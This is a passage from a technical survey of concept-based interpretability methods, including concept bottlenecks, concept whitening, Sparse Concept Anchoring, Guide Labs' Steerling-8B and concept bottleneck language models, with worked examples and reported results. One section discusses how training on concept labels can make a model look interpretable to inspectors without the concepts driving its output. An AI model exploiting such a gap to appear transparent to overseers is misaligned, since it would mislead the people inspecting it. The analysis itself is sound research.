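On the birds, joint training has the lowest error in both columns, so average concept accuracy does not reveal a leak. Interventions reveal more. When Koh and colleagues replaced all ten X-ray findings with the recorded values, the independent model became the most accurate of the three, since its f was trained on such values. In a joint X-ray model trained with λ at only 0.01, substituting the true findings slightly increased the error, which suggests that f relied on something in those coordinates other than the findings.

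The form in which f receives the concepts also matters. In the joint bird model, f takes unbounded scores. When Koh and colleagues converted these to probabilities between 0 and 1, the species error rose from 19.9 to 22.4 percent, but interventions worked better. They also replaced the small network inside the X-ray model's f with a single linear layer, which was easier to read but made interventions less effective. They could not explain why.

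*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes sequential training as a compromise that avoids the mismatch of independent training and reduces the leakage of joint training. All these schemes represent each concept with a single number. Concept embedding models use a vector instead, which leaves more room for additional information.

### Concept whitening

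Concept bottlenecks need concept labels on the images used for the task, but Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, instead collect a separate set of example images for each concept, such as pictures of airplanes. They insert a module into one layer that removes the correlations between the layer's coordinates, then rotates the axes so that each concept's examples have high values along that concept's axis.

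The first step is whitening. Let μ be the average output of the layer and Σ its covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair. The module replaces an output z with

w = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹.

Every coordinate of w has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two are correlated. Rotating the result preserves all of these properties, so whitening leaves the choice of axes open. The concept images determine it. Let mⱼ be the average whitened output for the examples of concept j. The module looks for perpendicular axes q₁, q₂ and so on, each of length 1, that maximize

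q₁ · m₁ + q₂ · m₂ + … + q_k · m_k,

where k is the number of concepts.

#### A two-dimensional case

The four images in the colour and size example are equally common. A layer with two coordinates could mix the two properties by outputting 2.2C − 0.4T and 2C + T, where C is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and T is 1 for large and −1 for small.

1. The average output is (0, 0). Each coordinate has variance 5, and their covariance is 4, which gives a correlation of 0.8.
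2. A suitable whitening matrix W has the rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). It turns the output for a large red object, (1.8, 3.0), into (0.2, 1.4).
3. The two red images have the average whitened output (0.8, 0.6). The two large images have the average (−0.6, 0.8).
4. These averages are perpendicular and have length 1, so they are themselves the best axes. Taking q₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and q₂ = (−0.6, 0.8) gives the highest possible total, 2.

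| Image | Layer output | After whitening | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large red | (1.8, 3.0) | (0.2, 1.4) | (1, 1) |
| Small red | (2.6, 1.0) | (1.4, −0.2) | (1, −1) |
| Large blue | (−2.6, −1.0) | (−1.4, 0.2) | (−1, 1) |
| Small blue | (−1.8, −3.0) | (−0.2, −1.4) | (−1, −1) |

The first coordinate now depends only on colour and the second only on size.

The result depends on colour and size being uncorrelated in the data. Suppose that 80 percent of red objects are large and 80 percent of blue objects are small, in both the concept examples and the task images. Colour and size then have a correlation of 0.6, but whitening requires uncorrelated axes. The best compromise makes the "red" coordinate about 1.19C − 0.40T, which equals 0.79 for a large red object and 1.58 for a small one. The coordinate changes with size even though its examples were correctly labelled, so it violates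 concept alignment.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of airplanes and sky, which often appear together. They suggest keeping only broad topics uncorrelated and allowing correlated axes within a topic, but leave this for future work.

#### Training and results

The module replaces a batch normalization layer, which already centres and rescales each coordinate. Training mostly holds the rotation fixed and adjusts the rest of the network to the task. After every 20 batches of images, it holds the rest of the network fixed and turns the axes slightly towards the concept examples, using an update formula that keeps the axes perpendicular. A network that has already learned the task usually needs only one more pass through its training images.

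Because of this alternation, the concept labels rotate the layer but never directly train the encoder to recognise a concept. Chen and colleagues found that an "airplane" axis in the second layer of a scene classifier responded to white or grey objects on blue backgrounds. In the sixteenth layer, the highest-scoring images did show airplanes. An axis is named after the concept that people chose the examples to illustrate, but the layer may only be able to represent something simpler.

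Chen and colleagues trained seven concepts at once and measured the cosine similarity between the representations of different concepts. The average was about 0.74 in an ordinary network, with or without an extra loss for classifying the concepts, and 0.05 with concept whitening. Training a network to recognise concepts therefore does not by itself make their directions perpendicular. However, whitening centres and decorrelates a layer, which tends to lower this similarity for any set of images, so the low average is weak evidence that each axis carries its own concept.

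A more direct test is to rank images by their value on a concept's axis and check whether examples of that concept come first. Across 14 concepts, the whitened axes generally did better than both the best single unit of an ordinary network and the directions that other methods found after training.

The downstream layers receive every axis, named or unnamed, so information can reach them without passing through a named concept. The method leaves the unnamed axes free to rotate among themselves. To test whether the network uses a named axis, Chen and colleagues shuffle that axis's values across the test images and measure how much the loss increases. Shuffling the "airplane" axis made the network worse at recognizing airfields but had almost no effect on its recognition of bedrooms.

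### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Concept whitening constrains a whole layer and needs a set of examples for each concept. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, reserve a place in the representation for one or two concepts and let training determine where the others go. They tested this on an autoencoder that receives a colour as red, green and blue values and must reproduce it from a representation with four or five coordinates.

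The encoder rescales every representation z to length 1, so that all colours lie on the surface of a sphere. Before training, the researchers choose a direction v for the concept. For red this is the first axis, (1, 0, 0, 0). The loss has three parts:

- the squared error of the reconstructed colour
- the average of (zᵢ · zⱼ)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of colours in a batch
- 1 − z · v, for colours labelled "red" only.

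For vectors of length 1, z · v is the cosine of the angle between them, so the anchor term is 0 when a labelled colour lies exactly on the reserved direction and 1 when it is perpendicular to it. The second part keeps the colours from crowding together. Because of the high power, it affects only near neighbours. Two colours with a cosine of 0.99 contribute 0.37, while two at 0.9 contribute less than 0.0001.

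#### How few labels

Pure red received the label "red" only 8 percent of the time, and the chance fell steeply for other colours. An orange with full red and half green had about a 0.8 percent chance of receiving it. Each model's 96,064 training examples included an average of 83 "red" labels, or about 0.09 percent.

That percentage is easy to misread because the appendix describes a training grid of only 512 colours. The 96,064 examples would then be repeated draws from this grid, with each colour appearing nearly 190 times and a small number of reddish colours labelled repeatedly. The experiment shows that occasional, inconsistent labels can position a concept, but the same share of labels would be harder to obtain for 96,064 different photographs.

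#### Suppressing and deleting red

Knowing where a representation encodes a concept makes it possible to remove that concept. Fraser and Wielopolski tried two methods, suppression and deletion. Suppression subtracts the part of the representation z that points along the reserved direction v, leaving z − (z · v)v, and can be switched on or off while the model runs. Deletion permanently sets the weights into and out of the reserved coordinate to 0.

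With the anchor alone, cyan, the opposite of red, settled on the negative side of red's axis, so deleting that coordinate damaged both colours. The researchers trained a second design with five coordinates and two more loss terms. One penalized z₁² for every colour, which reserves the first axis for the labelled examples. The other penalized colours on the negative side of that axis. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for the best model of each design, with each colour channel running from 0 to 1.

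| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, deletion | With added terms, suppression | With added terms, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, outputting middle grey instead of red gives an error of 0.25, and outputting a random colour gives 0.33 on average. Deleting red therefore left the model about as inaccurate as random guessing.

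Fraser and Wielopolski also reserved a two-dimensional plane for vivid colours, using about 108 labels. The hues formed a circle within it. Deleting the plane damaged all the vivid colours tested and left black, grey and white intact. Being able to reserve a plane matters for concepts such as hue, which have no natural endpoints and do not fit on a single axis.

The table shows the most selective of 60 training runs for each design. Across all runs, the colour's similarity to red explained an average of 95 percent of the variation in damage from suppression (standard deviation 2 points) and 86 percent for deletion (standard deviation 15 points), so deletion's success depended much more on the random starting weights. Training also required hand-tuned schedules that changed the weight of each term over time, because the researchers found no fixed weights that worked.

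The task was also easy because the input already contains a number for the amount of red. The experiments used a decoder that reproduced the colour, but no classifier. They show that a few labels can put a concept in a known place, but they do not test whether this makes a downstream model easier to understand. Fraser and Wielopolski regard the method's use in language models as an open question.

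### Correcting concepts during training

*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) uses a person's corrections to retrain the model, whereas an intervention in a concept bottleneck corrects one prediction and leaves the model unchanged. The paper's autoencoder has a separate set of slots for each category, such as colour or shape. For each image, it picks the best-matching slot in each category, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these choices.

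The labels are pairs of images that share a known category, for example two blue objects of different shapes. During training, the model swaps the two images' colour codes, then reconstructs both images. If the codes carry only colour, the reconstructions are still accurate, but if a code also carries shape, the swap introduces errors and the loss rises.

At this stage the slots have no names. A person looks at the typical picture the decoder produces for each slot and decides whether it shows a sensible concept. The person can then add rules, such as "never use this slot" or "use that slot for these images", and each rule becomes a new term in the loss. A spare slot can represent a new concept, such as a colour missing from the original data.

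Stammer and colleagues used 5,000 training pairs of plain geometric shapes in four colours and simulated the human feedback. Real users would have a harder job, because they can reject only the faults they notice in a typical picture.

### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Labels needed | What the labels fix | What stays free | What the next part of the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
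| Label term in an autoencoder | Factor values for 100 or 1,000 images | The coordinate, direction and rough scale of each labelled factor | Surplus coordinates and unlabelled factors | The whole representation |
| Independent or sequential bottleneck | Every concept on every training image | The encoder's target for each concept | Prediction errors, and how the downstream model combines the concepts | Predicted concepts only |
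| Joint bottleneck | The same | Approximate concept values, more strictly as λ rises | Small deviations that help the task | Predicted concepts only |
| Concept whitening | A separate set of example images for each concept | The rotation of one layer | What the layer learns, and all unnamed axes | Named and unnamed axes |
| Sparse Concept Anchoring | About 80 positive labels for one concept | The direction of that concept | All other concepts, and the far end of the axis unless further terms clear it | The whole representation, tested only with a decoder |
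| Interactive correction | Pairs that share a known category, plus a person's rules | The slots that the rules cover | Faults that the person does not notice | The chosen slots, tested with a decoder |

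## Concept constraints in language models

A language model scores every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary at each position in a text. The right token may depend on grammar, spelling, tone or facts as well as the topic, and no list of named concepts covers all of these. Designers who want labelled concepts therefore usually add a side channel to carry the remaining information, and how interpretable the model is depends on how much each prediction depends on that channel.

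The main large-scale attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Guide Labs released in February 2026. The company's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), presents it as the first inherently interpretable language model, and a later technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, gives the details. All the figures for Steerling-8B are the company's own. The model's weights are public, but no independent test appears to have been published.

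### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, trained to restore tokens that have been replaced with a mask symbol. For each position, the network's layers produce a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary language model then computes a score, or logit, for each token y by multiplying h with a stored vector W_y, number by number, and adding up the results (the dot product h · W_y). Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

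Steerling-8B has a concept module just before this last step. One small network gives each "known" concept, which has labels, a score kᵢ between 0 and 1. Another gives scores uⱼ to "discovered" concepts, which have no labels and take shape during training. Each concept also has a vector of its own, Kᵢ or Uⱼ. The module computes

k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ, û = Σ uⱼUⱼ and ε = h − k̂ − û.

The residual ε is whatever the concepts leave over. The last layer receives k̂ + û + ε, so the logit of token y is

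k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

The model has about 33,000 known and 100,000 discovered concepts, but its final version uses at most 32 known and 128 discovered ones at any position.

An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. It passed only k̂ + û to the last layer, so every prediction had to go through concept scores. Guide Labs later tried small models with and without a residual, and kept the residual because the models without it were much less capable.

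Because ε is defined by subtraction, the three parts always add up to h. After training, the last layer therefore receives the same hidden state it would have received without the module. The module divides h into named and unnamed parts but, unlike a concept bottleneck, does not restrict what reaches the output.

### One token's score

Suppose the text so far is "The bank raised its", and hidden states have only two numbers. Let h be (1.2, 1.0).

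- The known concept "monetary policy" has score 0.9 and vector (1, 0.5). "River geography" has score 0.1 and vector (−1, 0.5). Together they give k̂ = (0.8, 0.5).
- One discovered concept has score 0.5 and vector (0.4, 1.2), so û = (0.2, 0.6).
- The residual is ε = (1.2, 1.0) − (0.8, 0.5) − (0.2, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.1).

Let the token "rates" have the vector (2, 1) and "fees" the vector (2, 0).

| Part | Logit of "rates" | Logit of "fees" | Difference |
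|---|---|---|---|
| Known concepts | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Discovered concept | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Residual | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Total | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

"Monetary policy" contributes 0.9 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) = 2.25 to the logit of "rates", and "river geography" contributes −0.15. Known concepts make up 62 percent of that logit but only half of the difference between it and the logit of "fees". Since probabilities depend on the differences between logits, a list of the concepts that contributed most to a chosen token does not fully explain why the model gave that token a higher probability than another.

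### Where the labels came from

The training text was far too long for people to label. Guide Labs built the labels in three stages:

1. The company split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model described each chunk with free-form tags. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and merging near-duplicates left a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts.
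3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to any chunk and labelled the training text, about 11 billion chunks in all.

People therefore checked the vocabulary but did not define it. Nine annotators looked at lists of words typical of 100 concepts and found a clearly recognizable concept in 55 percent of their responses. For 34 of the concepts, annotators then rated how well different names fitted the words, from 1 to 5. The machine's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names written by other annotators and 2.72 for names borrowed from similar concepts. These ratings suggest that the names make sense to people, but they do not test whether the smaller model applied them to the right chunks. A language model judged how well the labels fitted the chunks and gave them an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

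### The losses behind the split

The usual loss for restoring hidden tokens cannot make a concept score match its name, so Guide Labs added three others.

- **Concept loss** compares the known scores with the labels. A label covers a whole chunk, so the model first computes the probability that concept c appears at least once, 1 − Π(1 − k_c,t), where k_c,t is its score at token t and the product runs over the chunk.
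- **Reconstruction loss** trains the discovered part û to match what remains of h after subtracting the known part that the true labels would give. This tends to shrink the residual.
- **Independence loss** penalizes covariance between k̂ and û, so that the discovered concepts do not duplicate the known ones.

The company also dropped the residual at random during training to discourage the model from relying on it. Early in training, the scores for known concepts often came from the labels, as in the independent training of a concept bottleneck. The company phased this out, and by the end the model used only its own scores.

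The concept loss only weakly constrains where in a chunk a concept appears. If all 150 tokens of a chunk have a score of 0.01, the formula gives a 78 percent probability that the concept is present, even though no token expresses it strongly. The independence loss can also miss nonlinear dependence between two quantities, because their covariance can still be zero.

### Scaling and benchmarks

To estimate how much the module hurts performance, Guide Labs trained small next-token and diffusion models with and without it, then fitted curves relating prediction loss to compute. With the module, loss fell slightly faster as compute grew, and the exponent went from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. The company does not interpret this as a benefit. The concept list has a fixed size, so it affects the smallest models most, making up about 89 percent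 of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but 4 percent in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs concludes that the module has a small, fixed effect on scaling and that the penalty does not grow.

The small models with concepts covered only a 31-fold range of compute, although the company describes the evidence as spanning three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest group of these models. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. A straight-line fit predicted 2.25, so the forecast depended heavily on the choice of curve.

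Across seven standard benchmarks, Guide Labs reports these average scores:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 |
| **Steerling-8B** | **51.6** |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. Steerling-8B leads the bottom two only because of GSM8K, a school mathematics test on which it scored 44.4 against their 17.4 and 13.1. Without that test, it would be behind both. The models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the concept module's effect on performance at full scale.

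Guide Labs also found that four measures of interpretability improved with compute. Training directly optimizes three of them: the concept loss, the independence loss and the share of the prediction outside the residual. For the fourth, a language model rated how well the tokens that each known concept promotes most match the concept's name. Steerling-8B averaged 3.77 out of 5.

### How much of a prediction passes through concepts

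Guide Labs first reported that the concept module accounted for over 84 percent of token-level contributions, and the technical report gives 87.6 percent. Both figures combine known (labelled) and discovered concepts, so the contribution of the labelled concepts alone cannot be determined from either figure.

People have to name the discovered concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) names them from the tokens each one promotes most. They include concepts for British spelling and typing errors. On the company's own measure of coherence, discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and known concepts 0.35 to 0.45.

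The share is also easy to overread because of how Guide Labs calculates it. The formula takes the absolute size of each part:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

In the example, this gives 3.1/3.4, or 91 percent. But if the known part were +5, the discovered part −5 and the residual 0.3, the formula would give the concepts a 97 percent share, even though they would cancel out and the whole logit would come from the residual.

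Removing the residual is a better test, because the prediction then has to come from the concepts. Guide Labs reports that removing it had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This result is the company's best evidence that Steerling-8B can work largely through its concepts, though the test again covers both kinds of concepts together.

### The objection to training on concept attributions

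Soon after the release, LessWrong forum user simulus objected in *simulus shortform* that a loss aligning scores with labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals people use to inspect it. Such training may improve those signals without making them a better guide to the model's computation.

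The linear path resolves part of the objection, because the concept is a term in the sum that produces the output. If someone sets "monetary policy" to 0 and holds the other parts fixed, the logit of "rates" falls by exactly 2.25, as the attribution predicts.

However, the residual also has to stay fixed. Suppose the module had given "monetary policy" a score of 0.2 instead of 0.9 for the same hidden state. The known part would be 1.75 lower and the residual 1.75 higher, so the logit would still be 3.4 and the same prediction would come with a different explanation. When the residual is present, h alone determines the size of the logit, and the concept scores only determine how the module divides it. The objection is therefore serious unless the residual matters little, which is why the removal test is important.

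Exact attribution at the last layer also does not show how the model computed the concept scores. Many ordinary network layers come before the concept module, and the word "rates" might already be determined in those layers. "Monetary policy" might then score highly simply because "rates" is a financial word, and the attribution would describe the chosen word without explaining why it was chosen. Ismail and colleagues trace a concept score back to the prompt by measuring how the score changes as each input token goes from the mask symbol to the actual word. This estimates which words mattered but does not show the steps in between. Guide Labs says that its guarantees cover particular attribution questions and do not make the whole network understandable.

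#### What the steering experiments add

Guide Labs' main interventions change the model's hidden state as it generates text. To steer towards a concept, the company adds the concept's vector to the hidden state in several layers. In one test with 72 randomly chosen concepts, a language model scored the steered text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for writing quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages.

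| Condition | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After pretraining, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but it made the writing worse. About a third of the concepts never activated, however strong the steering. The concept loss had trained the model to detect these concepts, but that was not enough to make them respond to steering.

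Guide Labs then trained directly for steering. One new loss rewarded a high concept score whenever the researchers added that concept's vector, and another rewarded words typical of the concept. The later result therefore shows that training can make a model respond to steering, but it is weak evidence that the same concepts drive the model's unsteered output.

Suppressing a concept pushes the hidden state away from it and also directly lowers the logits of words the concept promotes. Those words would become rarer whether or not the concept had any part in the model's reasoning. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) traces harmful text, such as instructions for explosive devices, to concepts and then suppresses them. This may be a useful control, but its success does not confirm that the trace found the cause.

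### Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) is a smaller, peer-reviewed project that tests the objection more directly, with one design for classifying text and another for generating it.

The classifier is a strict bottleneck, in which a linear layer predicts the class from the concepts alone. ChatGPT proposed between 208 and 476 concepts for each task, and a sentence-comparison model scored how well each concept fitted each text. On four data sets, the classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary fine-tuned model. It reached 98.1 percent on Yelp reviews, compared with 97.8 percent for the fine-tuned model, and 94.1 percent on film reviews, compared with 94.6 percent.

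Part of that accuracy came from a correction to the concept labels. ChatGPT had proposed concepts for each class, and Sun and colleagues set a concept's label to 0 whenever it belonged to a different class from the text. This raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on average, but it also made the labels partly reflect the text's class instead of its content. For example, if a negative restaurant review praises the food, the correction sets the label for "amazing flavors" to 0 because that concept belongs to the positive class.

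Because the classifier uses only the concepts, removing one tests whether it affects the predictions. Removing "overpriced" changed the predictions for 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79 percent of these reviews as complaining about high prices, so for most of them the concept both affected the prediction and matched its name.

#### The test in text generation

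The generator, based on Llama3-8B, needs a side channel. Sun and colleagues were concerned that the model would rely on this channel instead of the concepts, so they added adversarial training. They trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the side channel, while training the side channel to make those predictions uninformative.

They trained models with and without this step, using the class labels of each data set as concepts. To test steering, they set one concept to 100 and the others to 0, then used another classifier to check whether the generated text belonged to the chosen class.

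| Data set | Number of concepts | Concept accuracy without / with adversarial training | Successful steering without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 2 | 96.8% / 96.4% | 57% / 82% |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 98.3% / 98.6% | 69% / 95% |
| News topics (AGNews) | 4 | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

Without adversarial training, the DBpedia model identified the concept correctly 99.3 percent of the time, but setting a concept produced text on that topic only 21 percent of the time. A loss that rewards matching labels can therefore produce accurate concept scores that have little effect on the output, which was the concern raised in the LessWrong objection. Adversarial training largely fixed the problem in these models.

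On film reviews, the fix roughly doubled the perplexity of the generated text, from 59 to 116, which means another language model predicted the text less well. On the other three data sets, perplexity rose by at most about 7 percent, and Sun and colleagues consider small differences unimportant for fluency. The adversary is linear, so it could miss concept information that remains in the side channel in nonlinear form. These generators also had only 2 to 14 broad concepts, whereas Steerling-8B has to keep about 33,000 known concepts, many of them closely related, separate from everything else it has learned.

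## Whether a labelled coordinate means what its label says

Training on concept labels teaches an encoder to reproduce the annotators' labels. A coordinate means what its name suggests only if those labels match the images and the encoder detects the named property itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

### What the labels record

The majority vote gave every bird of a species the same labels, so a bird from a striped-breasted species is labelled "striped breast" even in a photograph taken from behind. An encoder can match that label only by recognizing the species, or a group of similar species, from the back and wings. It has then inferred the breast pattern from the species, although a reader of the downstream model would assume that the pattern was detected and used to identify the species. The test images are labelled the same way, so the error of 3 to 4 percent that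 Koh and colleagues report measures agreement with a description of the species and cannot show whether the encoder detected the pattern in the photograph.

The majority vote also mixes real differences between birds with differences between annotators. Male northern cardinals are red and females are mostly brown, so a single set of colours for the species must be wrong about one sex. Each bird photograph and most of the X-ray findings had only one annotator, so it is unknown how often two people would disagree about the same picture.

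Even careful annotators disagree about properties that come in degrees. Suppose sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and one annotator calls everything above 0.4 large while another starts at 0.6. They would rank all the objects in the same order, yet they disagree about whether a fifth of them are large. If each labels a random half of the training images, the encoder's loss is lowest when it outputs 0 below 0.4, 1 above 0.6 and 0.5 in between. The 0.5 reflects the annotators' different thresholds, but a reader might take it to mean that the object is medium-sized or that the encoder could not see it clearly.

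Some researchers avoid the problem by discarding images that are hard to label. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, used CelebA, a set of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They dropped every face without a single clear hair colour, such as those labelled both blonde and black, and kept about 127,000 images. This makes the labels consistent, but the results don't cover the discarded faces.

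### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, can label images in place of human annotators. CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wing", Grounding DINO detects regions that match it, and LLaVA answers a yes-or-no question about it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared the three models' labels with those supplied with three image collections. All three models used the collections' own lists of concepts. The table gives precision (the share of a model's labels that were right) and recall (the share of the right labels that it found), averaged over the concepts.

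| Labeller | 3D Shapes | CelebA faces | CUB birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The vision-language models did worst on plain coloured shapes, the easiest images for a person. Debole and colleagues suspect that the computer-drawn scenes are too unlike the models' training images, and doubt that the models lack concepts such as colour and shape. The high scores on birds also call for caution, because the bird dataset has the same 112 attributes that Koh and colleagues kept after their vote, and a model that agrees with its labels may be agreeing about the species. Debole and colleagues left larger models for later work, so the table does not show how well current ones would do.

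A model trained on poor concept labels can still give good answers, so high task accuracy doesn't show that the labels were good. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, trained one bottleneck on CLIP's scores for 3D Shapes, where the task was to spot a red pill-shaped object. Its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.96 for the task and 0.57 for the concepts.

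The same paper tests a compromise in which experts label a few hundred images and software extends their labels to the rest. To decide whether a new picture shows a black wing, the software relies mainly on the expert-labelled pictures whose CLIP representations are close to that of the new one. The similarity of two pictures at distance d is proportional to exp(−d²/2ρ²), so it falls to 61 percent of its maximum at d = ρ and to about 1 percent at d = 3ρ. This technique, a Gaussian process, also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and the researchers used those estimates to choose which concepts to label next. The table shows the average F1 score of the concepts.

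| Source of the concept labels | 3D Shapes | CelebA | Skin lesions | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data set's labels for all training images | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Vision-language model only (best of three designs) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| 340 labelled images, ordinary bottleneck | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| 340 labelled images, Gaussian process with CLIP | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.82 |

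With 340 labelled images, between 0.7 and 7 percent of each training set, the combined method beat the machine labels on all four collections. Its calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, was also lower, at 0.02 to 0.04 compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for bottlenecks trained on every label. Some of the gain over the ordinary bottleneck must come from CLIP's earlier training, because the ordinary bottleneck was trained from scratch. The "experts" were again the stored labels, including any faults in them.

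On the bird data, the combined method had higher concept accuracy than the best machine-labelled model but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.56 against 0.61). A gain in concept accuracy can therefore come with more mixing between concepts.

### Concept alignment

In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues state exactly what a coordinate needs in order to deserve its name. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, extend the definition to encoders with some randomness in their output. A coordinate z is aligned with a concept g if

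z = μ(g, n),

where n is independent noise and the function μ meets two conditions:

1. As long as g stays fixed, z does not change, even if somebody forcibly changes all the other factors.
2. Averaged over the noise, z always rises as g rises, or always falls.

The definition comes from an imagined game in which a person has a knob for each concept and a display of the model's coordinates. The person turns the colour knob, watches which coordinate changes and how, and names that coordinate "colour". If the size knob also changed it, the person could not tell what to call it.

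The condition on direction (monotonicity) makes alignment stricter than disentanglement. Suppose an encoder gives small, medium and large objects the values 2, 1 and 3. This coordinate depends on size alone and determines it, so it is disentangled. If a linear downstream model gives this coordinate, labelled "size", a positive weight, a reader will expect larger objects to score higher, but medium objects will score lower than small ones. The condition adds little for a yes-or-no concept, because there are only two values to put in order.

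Alignment always depends on whose vocabulary is used. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Similarly, the people who labelled an existing data set may have used a familiar word in a different sense from the person now reading it. The definition of alignment does allow several coordinates to carry the same concept, as when one gives a temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit, and a reader can trace both back to a single property.

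### High accuracy without alignment

Suppose that every red object in the training images is large and every blue one is small. An encoder that measures only size gets every colour label right. Test images from the same source follow the same pattern, so the encoder's concept accuracy is 100 percent on those too. On a collection with all four combinations of colour and size in equal numbers, accuracy falls to 50 percent, because the encoder labels small red objects blue and large blue objects red.

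The same problem arises even when the pattern linking colour to size is imperfect. If 3 percent of the objects break the pattern, a size detector gets 3 percent of the colour labels wrong, which is about the error rate of the bird bottlenecks. Nobody could tell from that error rate alone whether the coordinate followed colour or size.

Interventions would not expose the fault either. When the encoder encodes a small red object as blue, a person can set r to 1, and the downstream model will correctly output "small red". This works because the downstream rule is correct, but it does not test how the encoder computes r.

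Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*, deliberately created a similar fault. They trained one bottleneck on dSprites images with an added background colour that matched the class 75 percent of the time, and an identical bottleneck on the original images. When they tested both on original images, the two models predicted the concepts with similarly high accuracy. But the model trained with coloured backgrounds struggled to predict the class, even though the class depends only on those concepts. The researchers attribute this to its concept coordinates also carrying the background colour, which the test images lacked.

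Researchers can also look for such faults by checking which pixels a concept score depends on. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, the paper with the one-concept models, Margeloiu and colleagues did this with saliency methods, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. They concluded that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input images. For the birds, the labels partly explain this. If "striped breast" is applied to birds whose breast is hidden, training rewards the encoder for using other parts of the image.

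A saliency map is more useful for casting doubt on a coordinate's label than for confirming it. Marconato and colleagues describe a map that highlights the pixels of a red sports car but doesn't show whether the model responded to the car, its redness or its sportiness. Similarly, a colour detector and a size detector would both highlight the object. Only a picture to which one detector should respond and the other should not, such as one of a small red object, can distinguish them.

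### GlanceNets

Marconato and colleagues built GlanceNets to improve alignment by combining a concept bottleneck with a variational autoencoder. The encoder produces named coordinates, which have concept labels, and unnamed ones. The decoder reconstructs the image from both kinds, but the downstream model, a single linear layer, receives only the named coordinates. The unnamed coordinates can therefore hold the rest of the information in the image without passing it to the downstream model.

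Training maximizes the average of

E[log p(x | z) + log p(y | z_c)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) − γ · R,

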